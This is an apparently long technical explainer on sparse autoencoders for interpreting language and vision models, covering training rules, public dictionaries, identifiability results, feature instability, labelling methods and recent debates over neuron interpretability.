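The L1 penalty has an unwanted side effect, called *shrinkage*. Suppose an activation contains a single feature with a true strength of a, and the SAE gives it a strength of f. The value of f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2 (or 0 if a is smaller than λ/2). With a = 3 and λ = 1, f is 2.5. The penalty is meant to remove weak, unnecessary features, but it also reduces every strong one by the same amount. The decoder can't compensate, because its columns have a fixed length. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) explicitly uses the same operation, called soft thresholding, which subtracts a constant from the size of each strength and sets any result below zero to zero.

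Newer SAEs avoid shrinkage by determining whether a feature is active separately from estimating its strength. A *TopK* SAE keeps the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero. It needs no penalty, so the loss is just the squared error, and researchers can choose L0 directly. A *JumpReLU* SAE gives each feature its own threshold θ, setting readings below θ to zero and leaving those above it unchanged.

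The table applies each rule to two sets of readings, assuming that the feature directions are at right angles.

| Rule | Readings (3, 0.4, 0.2) | Readings (3, 2.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no penalty | (3, 0.4, 0.2) | (3, 2.8, 0.2) |
| L1 penalty with λ = 1 | (2.5, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.3, 0) |
| TopK with K = 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 2.8, 0) |

The second column of results shows the disadvantage of TopK. TopK can discard a strong feature because another is slightly stronger, and it allows the same number of features for every token, however complicated the context. He et al. therefore train with TopK and then replace it with a fixed threshold, chosen so that K features are active on average.

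JumpReLU is harder to train. Its loss penalises the number of active features directly:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of features with f > 0)

A tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change this number, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move the threshold. The usual solution is to compute an approximate gradient, as if each jump were spread over a narrow band. Lieberum and colleagues found that the SAE is sparse but rebuilds activations less accurately than it could if the band is too wide, and that the gradient is too noisy for the thresholds to train at all if the band is too narrow. They chose JumpReLU because it was slightly more accurate at the same sparsity in earlier comparisons.

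McDougall and colleagues changed the penalty to λ(2/L*)(L0 − L*)², which pushes the number of active features, L0, towards a target L* from both sides. A second penalty on features that are active too often eliminated all features active on more than 10% of tokens. They also say they are now less excited about new SAE architectures, which seems reasonable since the differences between TopK and JumpReLU appear small.

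*Matryoshka* SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, train smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, for example, training could add up the reconstruction errors from using only the first 1,000, only the first 8,000, and all 32,000. The first 1,000 must therefore reconstruct activations without the rest, which favours general features, and the later ones add detail. The main purpose is to reduce *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs where the general one should also be active. Researchers can combine this training with any of the rules in the table. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes dictionaries that combine it with a version of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch. Their inner dictionaries are especially small, to make the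 most frequent features easier to study.

### The same factorisation in vision

Researchers who study image models arrived at a very similar method from a different direction. They wanted to avoid having to collect example photos for every concept activation vector (CAV), so they began to extract concepts from the activations automatically. Fel and colleagues showed that several of these methods fit one formula, which Gordon and colleagues also use:

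X ≈ CW

Each column of X is the activation for one image or part of an image. The columns of C are the concept vectors, and each column of W lists how strongly each concept is present in one activation. This is the SAE's decoder equation without the offset, applied to many activations at once, with C in place of W_dec and W in place of the strengths.

The methods differ in the constraints they put on W and C. In K-means clustering, each column of W has a single 1 and is otherwise zero, so every activation is approximated by the centre of one cluster. A photo of a dog on grass has to count as either "dog" or "grass". ACE, an early method for finding concepts automatically, clusters activations this way. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which ICE and CRAFT use, allows any mixture of concepts but requires every entry of C and W to be non-negative, so it only suits activations that are never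 negative, such as those after a ReLU. Principal component analysis requires the concept vectors to be at right angles and allows negative strengths. An SAE allows concept vectors that are not at right angles and have negative entries, but requires the strengths to be non-negative and mostly zero.

For a new image, an SAE computes the strengths in one step with its encoder, while most of the factorisation methods solve a small optimisation problem. Gordon and colleagues solve one with an L1 penalty for each image. They get their concept vectors from CLIP by looking for directions along which matching images and captions vary together, then match each vector to the name of an object class. Their dictionary has no more vectors than the space has dimensions, so unlike most SAEs it isn't designed to separate concepts in superposition. In one demonstration, they swapped the strengths of "cube"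 and "cylinder" in an image's representation and generated a new picture in which the two shapes were exchanged.

### Dictionaries that anyone can download

Training SAEs for every layer of a model is too expensive for most researchers, so much of the field relies on a few public collections.

| Collection | Models | Layers | Features per dictionary | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | all | 16,000 and 65,000 (2B) or 131,000 (9B); up to 1 million at selected layers | JumpReLU |
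| | Gemma 2 27B | 3 of 46 | 131,000 | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B | all 32 | 32,000 and 128,000 | TopK, converted to JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | all | 16,000 and 256,000; up to 1 million at four layers | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | all | 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK with K = 50 or 100 |

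The Gemma and Llama collections cover the residual stream and the attention and MLP outputs, except that for Gemma 2 27B they cover only the residual stream. They also include some transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding a single activation. Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, but it includes mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, Matryoshka training helps the newer Gemma dictionaries detect more useful concepts. The LessWrong collection adds Matryoshka SAEs for all layers of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B.

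Many of these dictionaries were trained on base models, which continue text but haven't learned to act as assistants. Researchers often apply them to the assistant version of the same model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) does this for two of its three models. For the third, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it uses an SAE from the company Goodfire with 65,000 features, trained on layer 19 of the assistant model itself. Gemma Scope 2 includes a version of every dictionary fine-tuned for the assistant models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe SAEs for the assistant versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They announced in June that the weights would be released in the coming months.

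Companies have trained much wider dictionaries on their own models, with up to 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Outside researchers can't check these in the same way because the models' weights aren't public.

### Passing a concept direction through an SAE

A concept direction has as many entries as an activation, so it can be passed through an SAE's encoder to find out which features it consists of, but the result can be badly misleading. Before steering with a direction for honesty, for example, it would be useful to know if it contained a feature for politeness. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why this method can fail. Their main example is a direction for corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction. They computed it as a difference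 of means in the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B and decomposed it with a Gemma Scope SAE.

One problem is that the direction was much shorter than the activations the SAE was trained on, so its dot products with the encoder rows were small and the offsets in b_enc largely determined the result. Mayne and colleagues showed this by encoding a vector of zeros, which contains no concept. Four of the five strongest features were the same as for the corrigibility direction. The strongest, feature 4888, activated at 95.04 for the corrigibility direction and 89.06 for the zero vector.

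Making the direction longer doesn't solve this. Activations contain a large component that is present regardless of the text, and the encoder's offsets are adjusted to cancel it. For feature 4888, the average activation gives a strongly negative dot product, and an offset of 86.20 brings the total back to around zero. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's removes the shared component from the concept direction, so the offset has nothing to cancel, and scaling the direction can't restore that component.

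The other problem is that SAE strengths can't be negative. Subtracting one group of activations from another should give a negative amount of any feature that is stronger in the subtracted group. Of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on prompts with the non-corrigible answer. The encoder can only give such features a strength of zero, which makes them look irrelevant.

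Negative amounts can also show up as features that have nothing to do with the concept. In the three-direction example, suppose a concept removes d₃, so its direction is −d₃. Because the three directions add up to zero, −d₃ equals d₁ + d₂, and the encoder outputs ½ for each of the two uninvolved features, d₁ and d₂, and 0 for d₃. Mayne and colleagues found this in a real SAE. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the non-corrigible prompts but not on the corrigible ones, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with the direction of feature 3517. The corrigibility direction had a large positive component along feature 3517, so the SAE activated that feature instead, even though it was rarely active on either set of prompts.

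Other methods keep the dictionary but replace the encoder with a search for the best strengths. This avoids the problem with the offsets, but the search must also allow negative strengths, and then several combinations may fit equally well. Mayne and colleagues suggest a simpler solution, which they had not yet tested, of encoding the activations from both groups and then subtracting the strengths. Every input to the SAE is then an ordinary activation, and the differences can be negative. In the three-direction example, encoding d₃ and the zero vector separately gives the correct differences, −1 for d₃ and 0 for the others. However, the result contains the reconstruction errors of both groups.

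The Qwen team describes a closely related way of choosing features for steering, in which researchers run examples with and without a concept through the encoder and rank the features by how much their average strengths differ. The labels can still be confounded, but the ranking may now show the confound. If all the French examples are news articles and the dictionary has separate features for French and for news, both would rank high, and the researcher could discard the one for news.

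## What mathematics and tests with known answers show

An SAE is trained to produce sparse, accurate reconstructions, which doesn't guarantee that it finds the directions the model uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that many sparse decompositions can score about equally well, so sparsity narrows the choice but doesn't single out one decomposition. Statisticians call a decomposition *identifiable* if the data allow only one answer, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering the features.

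### When the data determine the dictionary

Reconstruction alone can't separate two concepts that always occur together. Suppose their directions, d₁ and d₂, are at right angles and both always have the same strength a, so the activation is a(d₁ + d₂). Two features, one for each concept, rebuild it exactly with strengths that add up to 2a, but a single feature along the diagonal does the same with a strength of only 1.41a. Training will favor the single feature, even if the model's later layers use the two concepts for different purposes. More text of the same kind won't help, because neither concept ever appears in it without the other.

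Concepts can be hard to separate even if they only sometimes occur together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a threshold for co-occurrence above which its training algorithm no longer recovers all the features.

There are conditions under which the answer is unique. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a uniqueness theorem that assumes the following:

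- Every activation is exactly a sum of at most K out of M fixed directions, with non-negative strengths.
- The directions are distinct enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out.
- Every set of K features occurs together somewhere, with strengths that vary freely.

Then no other exact dictionary of the same size has a limit of K or less. A dictionary with fewer directions needs at least 2K features for some inputs.

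Real activations probably don't meet all these conditions. SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly, and concepts often form hierarchies. For example, a text about jazz is always also about music. For simple hierarchies, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result that covers when each feature is active but not its exact direction. They also note that the uniqueness theorem doesn't show that real models are built from such directions.

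Even if the dictionary is known, it may be unclear which concepts are present in an activation. Take three features in a plane, with directions (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for news and (0.71, 0.71) for sport. The activation (2, 1) is 2 × French + 1 × news, but it is also 1 × French + 1.41 × sport. Both answers are exact and use two features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any accurate encoder can be replaced by another that is equally accurate but activates different features on some inputs. They therefore test whether two training runs agree on the features' strengths as well as their directions. Their modified TopK SAE allows negative strengths and encourages features that are active together to have distinct directions. It was more consistent between runs and more accurate than a standard TopK SAE.

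### Recovering planted directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of features and the correct L0.

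When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK (the batch-wide version of TopK) recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200, where a direction counted as found if a feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. These SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

In a more realistic version, the rarest directions appeared about once in 300,000 samples and the most common about once in 16. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

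The test is easier than a real language model in one way, because the planted features occur independently. But it is also more crowded, with one active feature for every 5 dimensions, while a typical SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B in the same study had one for every 14. The exact recovery rates may therefore not carry over to language models. The test does show that an SAE can explain most of the variance even when most of its directions are wrong.

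The bias towards common features agrees with the theory of Peng and colleagues. They prove that a good dictionary of m features recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features less common than the m-th. This guarantee is fairly weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of m, though far more could be recovered in simulations.

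### Two features in place of one

A perfectly accurate dictionary can also contain features that correspond to nothing in the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves this with a construction that is easy to check by hand. Suppose the activation is a·v, where v is a direction of length 1 and a is positive. Let u be a direction at right angles to v, which the activation doesn't contain at all. Now take two features at 60 degrees to v, on opposite sides:

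d₊ = 0.5v + 0.87u

d₋ = 0.5v − 0.87u

If both have strength a, the parts along u cancel and the reconstruction is exact:

a·d₊ + a·d₋ = a·v

Switching off d₋ leaves 0.5a·v + 0.87a·u. This removes half of the real signal and adds a larger component along u, which was absent before. The squared error is 0.25a² + 0.75a² = a², the same as from switching off both features. With features at 80 degrees to v, switching off one would cause about 8.3 times as much squared error as switching off both.

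Researchers often rank features by how much the model's predictions get worse when they switch each one off. A feature like d₋ could rank very high even though most of the damage comes from breaking a cancellation. The choice of u is also arbitrary. If a second training run instead used a direction perpendicular to both u and v, its features would have cosine similarities of only 0.25 in absolute value with those of the first run, even though both dictionaries would be perfect.

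The construction requires a training rule that doesn't penalise large strengths. The two strengths add up to 2a, while a single feature along v needs a strength of only a, so an L1 penalty favours the single feature. The TopK rule doesn't favour it as long as both features fit within the limit of K. In practice, the problem appeared with TopK, BatchTopK and one version of JumpReLU, but not with ReLU and an L1 penalty.

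It also requires a strong signal along one direction. Many language models have one because of *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few entries at a few positions. In the middle layers of the ten models in the study, a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance. The SAEs rebuilt it from 38 to 106 features that each pointed partly along it, and at most 2.6% of these features recurred in another run. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature at right angles to the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage, as expected from the example. The two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction was weakest, didn't have this problem.

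Researchers can fix this in several fairly easy ways. Adding a small penalty on strengths to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or accuracy. Researchers can also subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. For an existing SAE, they can exclude features that lean towards this direction from the ranking. In a test on Pythia-1.4B, researchers tried to flip the model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 features. This never worked with the original ranking, but it worked in about 32% of cases with the corrected one.

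### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Many of the less important features also fail to recur. Even after the dominant direction was dealt with, only 44–68% of all features had a match in another run. Paulo and Belrose had earlier trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B with the same data but different random starting weights, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. In these studies, two features match if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which is far above chance in thousands of dimensions but allows the directions to differ by about 45 degrees.

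In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable because the models, dictionary sizes and training settings differ.

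The features that recur also seem to matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off stable and unstable features, using four times as many unstable ones because these are active less often. Switching off the stable ones still had a much larger effect on the reconstruction and on the model's next-token predictions. Unstable features more often respond to superficial patterns in the text. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones.

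However, the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same lower-dimensional subspace, like different pairs of axes drawn in the same plane, so they aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues planted features in a small subspace of artificial data and confirmed that SAEs can recover the subspace without recovering the individual features.

A dictionary can be useful without being unique, just as different pairs of axes can describe every point in a plane. If an explanation depends on a particular feature, though, it seems worth checking that the feature recurs across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs and used the most stable ones to start a new dictionary of the normal size. After brief further training, it was nearly as accurate as a standard SAE.

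### Wider dictionaries, splitting and absorption

The features also depend on the dictionary's width, because general features often split in wider dictionaries. Leask and colleagues concluded from such changes that SAE features are not canonical units of analysis. If they are right, no width gives the definitive list of a model's concepts.

Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in 2024, is harder to notice because the general feature remains but doesn't activate on some texts where it should. The sparsity objective encourages this by favoring reconstructions with fewer active features. Suppose the activations for text about jazz contain both a music direction, m, and a jazz direction, j. With separate features for m and j, two features are active on every jazz text. If the jazz feature instead has the direction m + j, it can reconstruct the same activation alone. The music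 feature can then stay off, which makes music appear to be absent from texts about jazz.

Peng and colleagues give a real example from Gemini's embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. In a dictionary with 512 features, one feature was active on 88–100% of inputs starting with "ah", "ab", "ap" or "as". In a dictionary with 2,048 features, the closest equivalent was still active on every "ah" input, but on only 24% of those starting with "ab", 34% with "ap" and 39% with "as". Separate features covered most of these inputs instead. The direction of the "ab" feature was roughly 0.85 times a pure "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the general "a" direction, which is the kind of mixture that absorption produces.

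The general feature recovered in still wider dictionaries. It also stopped splitting when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features per input as the largest ones, so at least some splitting may come from a sparsity limit that is too tight.

Dictionaries of different widths also agree more than the word "splitting" suggests. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis. This is good evidence that some features are not just artifacts of a particular dictionary. However, the study didn't test the internal layers of models that generate text, which are the focus of most SAE research.

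### Random networks and random dictionaries

If a test score is evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned, the score should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained TopK SAEs on the normal models and on copies with random weights. In some copies, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the original weights. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated.

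In many settings, SAEs for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained models on reconstruction and on automated tests of whether a description predicts where a feature is active. The control scored close to chance on the description tests. The gap between trained and random models was clearer for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer.

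A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an SAE can find features for individual words, and these are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random models were usually active on one or a few tokens in every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The trained and random models therefore seem to have different features, but the usual scores mostly don't reflect the difference. The result may also be specific to language, since Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

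Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version had fixed random decoder directions. Another could adjust its random decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A third had fixed random encoder weights. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Variance explained is for JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 160. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others. It is for BatchTopK SAEs at several sparsity levels.

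| SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The directions in the second row are not really random, so that row is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that began at right angles to it. The rows with fixed random parts are a cleaner comparison, and in those rows full training clearly improves both reconstruction and editing.

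Training helps much less with finding a feature that predicts a given label. The best single feature reached an accuracy of 0.70 whether the decoder was trained or random, and 0.65 with a random encoder. With over 70,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any label by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs, which seems fair. The results also support the view that a dictionary can be useful without being correct, since even random directions allowed some successful edits.

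### Concepts that need more than one direction

All of this assumes that each concept has a single direction, but some concepts may need a plane or a curve. For example, the days of the week repeat, so it is natural to represent them as points on a circle, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. A position on a circle takes two numbers to describe. Engels and colleagues argued in 2024 that some features in language models have several dimensions.

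Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle. The SAEs *tiled* the circle, meaning each feature pointed towards one part of it and was active only on a nearby arc. Adding tiles reduces the error. If n features point in evenly spaced directions and only the nearest one rebuilds each point, the largest squared error is sin²(180°/n) of the squared length, which is 50% for 4 features, 15% for 8 and 1.7% for 24. The SAEs kept improving this way until they had dozens of features for a single circle.

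Tiles can mislead someone who wants to steer a network. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart. Adding the Tuesday direction to a Monday activation of the same length gives a vector that points halfway between the two days and is 1.8 times as long as either. Turning Monday into Tuesday also requires subtracting the Monday direction.

Tiling could also use up features that would otherwise represent rarer concepts. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one common curved concept took up so many features that a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct concepts. This happens if the error falls slowly as tiles are added, while frequency falls quickly from common concepts to rare ones. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real models meet this condition. When they also varied the points' distance from the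 centre, the SAEs stopped tiling, and extra features soon stopped reducing the error. If real activations vary like this, the problem may be minor.

One proposed fix is to analyse features in groups. When 24 features tile a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so a cluster of nearly parallel features may indicate tiling. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of features, which would explain why different runs find different features in the same subspace.

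Other fixes keep individual features but try to make them reproducible. Fel and colleagues tie each feature's direction to actual activations. Nelson and colleagues treat groups of features as flat patches that together cover a curved surface. In their theory, different runs find nearly the same patches if the reconstruction is accurate, the data cover the surface densely, and features that occur together point in distinct directions and appear in enough different combinations. Someone would still have to examine how the patches fit together to discover, for example, that the days of the week form a circle.

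## Whether features mean what their labels say

Training an SAE produces numbered features without names, such as feature 9731 in one dictionary for GPT-2 Small. Finding out what concept a feature corresponds to, if any, requires looking at the texts that activate it. A dictionary can have over 100,000 features, so researchers usually use a language model for this.

### How a label is written and scored

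Peng and colleagues describe the basic procedure in *Position*:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text. Save some texts where the feature is very active and some where it is weak or inactive.
2. Show both groups to a language model and ask what the texts in the first group have in common. The answer becomes the feature's label.
3. Ask a language model which of a new set of texts fit the label, without showing it the feature's strengths. The label's score measures how well these answers agree with the feature's actual activity.

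Many of the labels are convincing. A feature labelled "Byzantine Empire" was active on English sentences about Constantinople and on French and Spanish phrases for the eastern empire. One label in a dictionary trained on US congressional speeches was "A person named Katie or Kathryn".

A label also depends on which model writes it. Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse features, lists two labels for feature 9731. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote "words related to cleaning or clearing", while GPT-4o-mini wrote "instances of the word 'clean' or its variations". Only the first label implies that the feature activates on "She cleared the table", but if all the strongest examples contain the word "clean", they fit both labels.

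### What the strongest examples leave out

A feature can activate strongly on one concept and weakly on others. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that seems to mean "God" but might also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even on text with no logical connection to God.

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 texts are about God, and the feature is active on 100 of the 1,000. *Precision* is the share of the texts activating the feature that fit its label. *Recall* is the share of the texts fitting the label that activate the feature. Both depend on how strong the feature has to be before it counts as active:

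| Minimum strength | Active texts | Active texts about God | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 10 | 100% | 20% |
| Medium | 40 | 25 | 63% | 50% |
| Anything above zero | 100 | 30 | 30% | 60% |

A language model shown only the ten texts that activate this feature most strongly will reasonably label it "God", even though 70% of the texts that activate it are about something else.

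The score may not reveal the problem either. If the test uses the ten strongest texts and ten random inactive ones, the label correctly predicts the feature's activity about 99% of the time. If the active half of the test is instead drawn from all 100 active texts, accuracy falls to about 64%. Testing on all 1,000 texts gives 91%, but predicting "inactive" every time would give 90%. So a label's score means little unless we know how the researchers chose the test texts.

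Sampling texts from the whole range of activation strengths helps assess a label's precision, but finding recall failures requires looking at texts where the feature is inactive. For instance, feature absorption may leave a music feature inactive on texts about jazz.

### Testing labels by experiment

Another way to check a label is to write new text that should activate the feature and see if it does. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this. It starts from the ten examples that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. It then writes a test sentence for each explanation, measures the feature's response, and uses the result to accept, reject or revise the explanation, or to try another sentence.

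They compared the resulting labels with labels from Neuronpedia's standard method, using GPT-5 for both. The features came from four layers in each of three models, ten per layer. *Predictive accuracy* measures how well a label predicts the feature's activity on text that wasn't used to write the label. *Generative accuracy* measures how reliably a language model can use the label to write new text that activates the feature.

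Averaged over the twelve layers, the standard labels had a predictive accuracy of 0.64 and a generative accuracy of 0.30, while the SAGE labels had 0.71 and 0.59. The gain in generative accuracy probably somewhat overstates how much better the SAGE labels are, because SAGE refines its labels with much the same kind of test. Some features remained hard to describe. At layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, generative accuracy rose only from 0.12 to 0.23, and predictive accuracy stayed at 0.65.

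One of the Qwen3-4B features had the standard label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". It responded to "can't" but did not activate at all on "won't" or "don't", so the label was too broad, unlike the "God" label, which was too narrow. Another feature, which the standard method had linked to land-based contexts such as habitats and animals, mainly responded to the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. A feature from Gemma-2-2B responded to locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once, but not to a sentence about locking a door. The experiment confirmed this feature's standard label and made its limits clearer.

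These tests cover only the inputs that activate a feature. Even an accurate label may not predict what happens when someone strengthens the feature. A good score also doesn't show that the model learned the concept during training, since features from networks with random weights often score about as well.

### Detecting concepts that already have labels

If a feature corresponds to a concept, it should help detect that concept in new text. The natural baseline is a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations.

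According to Peng and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token and another on the SAE's features for the same activations. They also tried small training sets, unbalanced classes and incorrect labels. The SAE classifier did not do better than the ordinary one in any of these settings. Simple methods also beat SAEs at detection on the AxBench benchmark.

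Peng and colleagues suggest that the SAE loses because its features contain less information than the original activation. But although an SAE can't add information, it could still make the existing information easier to use. In the earlier example of two properties stored in a single number, a ReLU recovers far more than any linear probe. Features could also have helped when labelled examples were scarce, because a classifier might need only one or two relevant features instead of thousands of activation entries. The experiments are therefore more informative than the argument, because they covered settings where SAEs could plausibly have had an advantage, and SAEs showed none.

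In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority because of such negative results. This seems reasonable for anyone who mainly wants to detect concepts they can already label. But a feature can correspond roughly to a concept and still detect it less well than a classifier trained to find it, so these results don't show that the features are meaningless. Peng and colleagues also cite more favourable results for SAEs on known concepts, especially when cost and efficiency matter.

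### Discovering concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues argue that the disappointing tests mostly measure the wrong thing. In detection and steering, the researcher starts with a concept and uses the method to find or produce it. But sometimes the researcher starts with only a question, such as which concepts make people click on a headline, and wants a list of possible answers. A probe can't provide that list, because someone has to choose the probe's concept first.

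A researcher can run thousands of headlines through a language model, use an SAE to compute the features, and look for features whose strengths predict the number of clicks. The researcher can then form hypotheses from the labels of those features. The concepts can be familiar ones, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks. Movva and colleagues did this kind of search on headlines and on congressional speeches, where they looked for concepts that predict a speaker's party. Peng and colleagues propose similar searches for concepts that bias a model's decisions or predict health outcomes.

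Discovery depends on accurate labels more than detection does, because the label is the result of a discovery task, while a detector can still work with a misleading one. If a feature for "can't" predicts clicks but is labeled "negative contractions", the researcher will end up with the wrong hypothesis.

Features can also pass a test by chance. If a dictionary has 16,000 features and none of them is related to clicks, a test with a 5% false positive rate will still pick out about 800.

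The same check addresses both problems. Once a label has suggested a concept, the researcher can have people or a language model mark that concept in new headlines and test whether it predicts clicks. This check doesn't use the SAE, so a bad label mostly wastes time instead of producing a false finding. The check can't help with concepts that never appeared in the list, either because the dictionary has no features for them or because their labels didn't describe them.

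### Are features clearer than neurons?

SAEs became popular largely because neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAE features improve on neurons, using Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, several kinds of SAE, and five datasets, some labelled by word and some by sentence.

Their score measures how differently a neuron or feature behaves on texts about different concepts. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which (with logarithms to base 2) is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, if we count only whether a neuron or feature is active, the distance is 0 for one that is active on half the texts about cats and half the texts about cars, and 0.73 for one that is active on 90% of the cat texts and 10% of the car texts.

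SAE features separated the concepts better than the models' neurons did. They also allowed more precise control over individual concepts when the researchers weakened units instead of switching them off.

This is decent evidence that SAEs reduce polysemanticity, but a feature can separate two concepts without having a single meaning. A feature that responds to cats and tax law but not to cars would separate cats from cars perfectly. The test would reveal the second meaning only if the dataset also included tax law.

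Other work suggests that neurons are more useful than their reputation implies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Roughly, this means that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than features. Using neurons also avoids having to train a dictionary and the errors a dictionary introduces. However, sparsity doesn't guarantee that each neuron is easy to understand, so even a short list of neurons may be hard to interpret.

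### The October 2026 neuron audit

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that most neurons already have one main meaning. He had previously helped establish the opposite view. He co-wrote influential work on image models in 2020 and started OpenAI's automated neuron-labelling project in 2023, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

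Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. His 2020 work presented it as mixing unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

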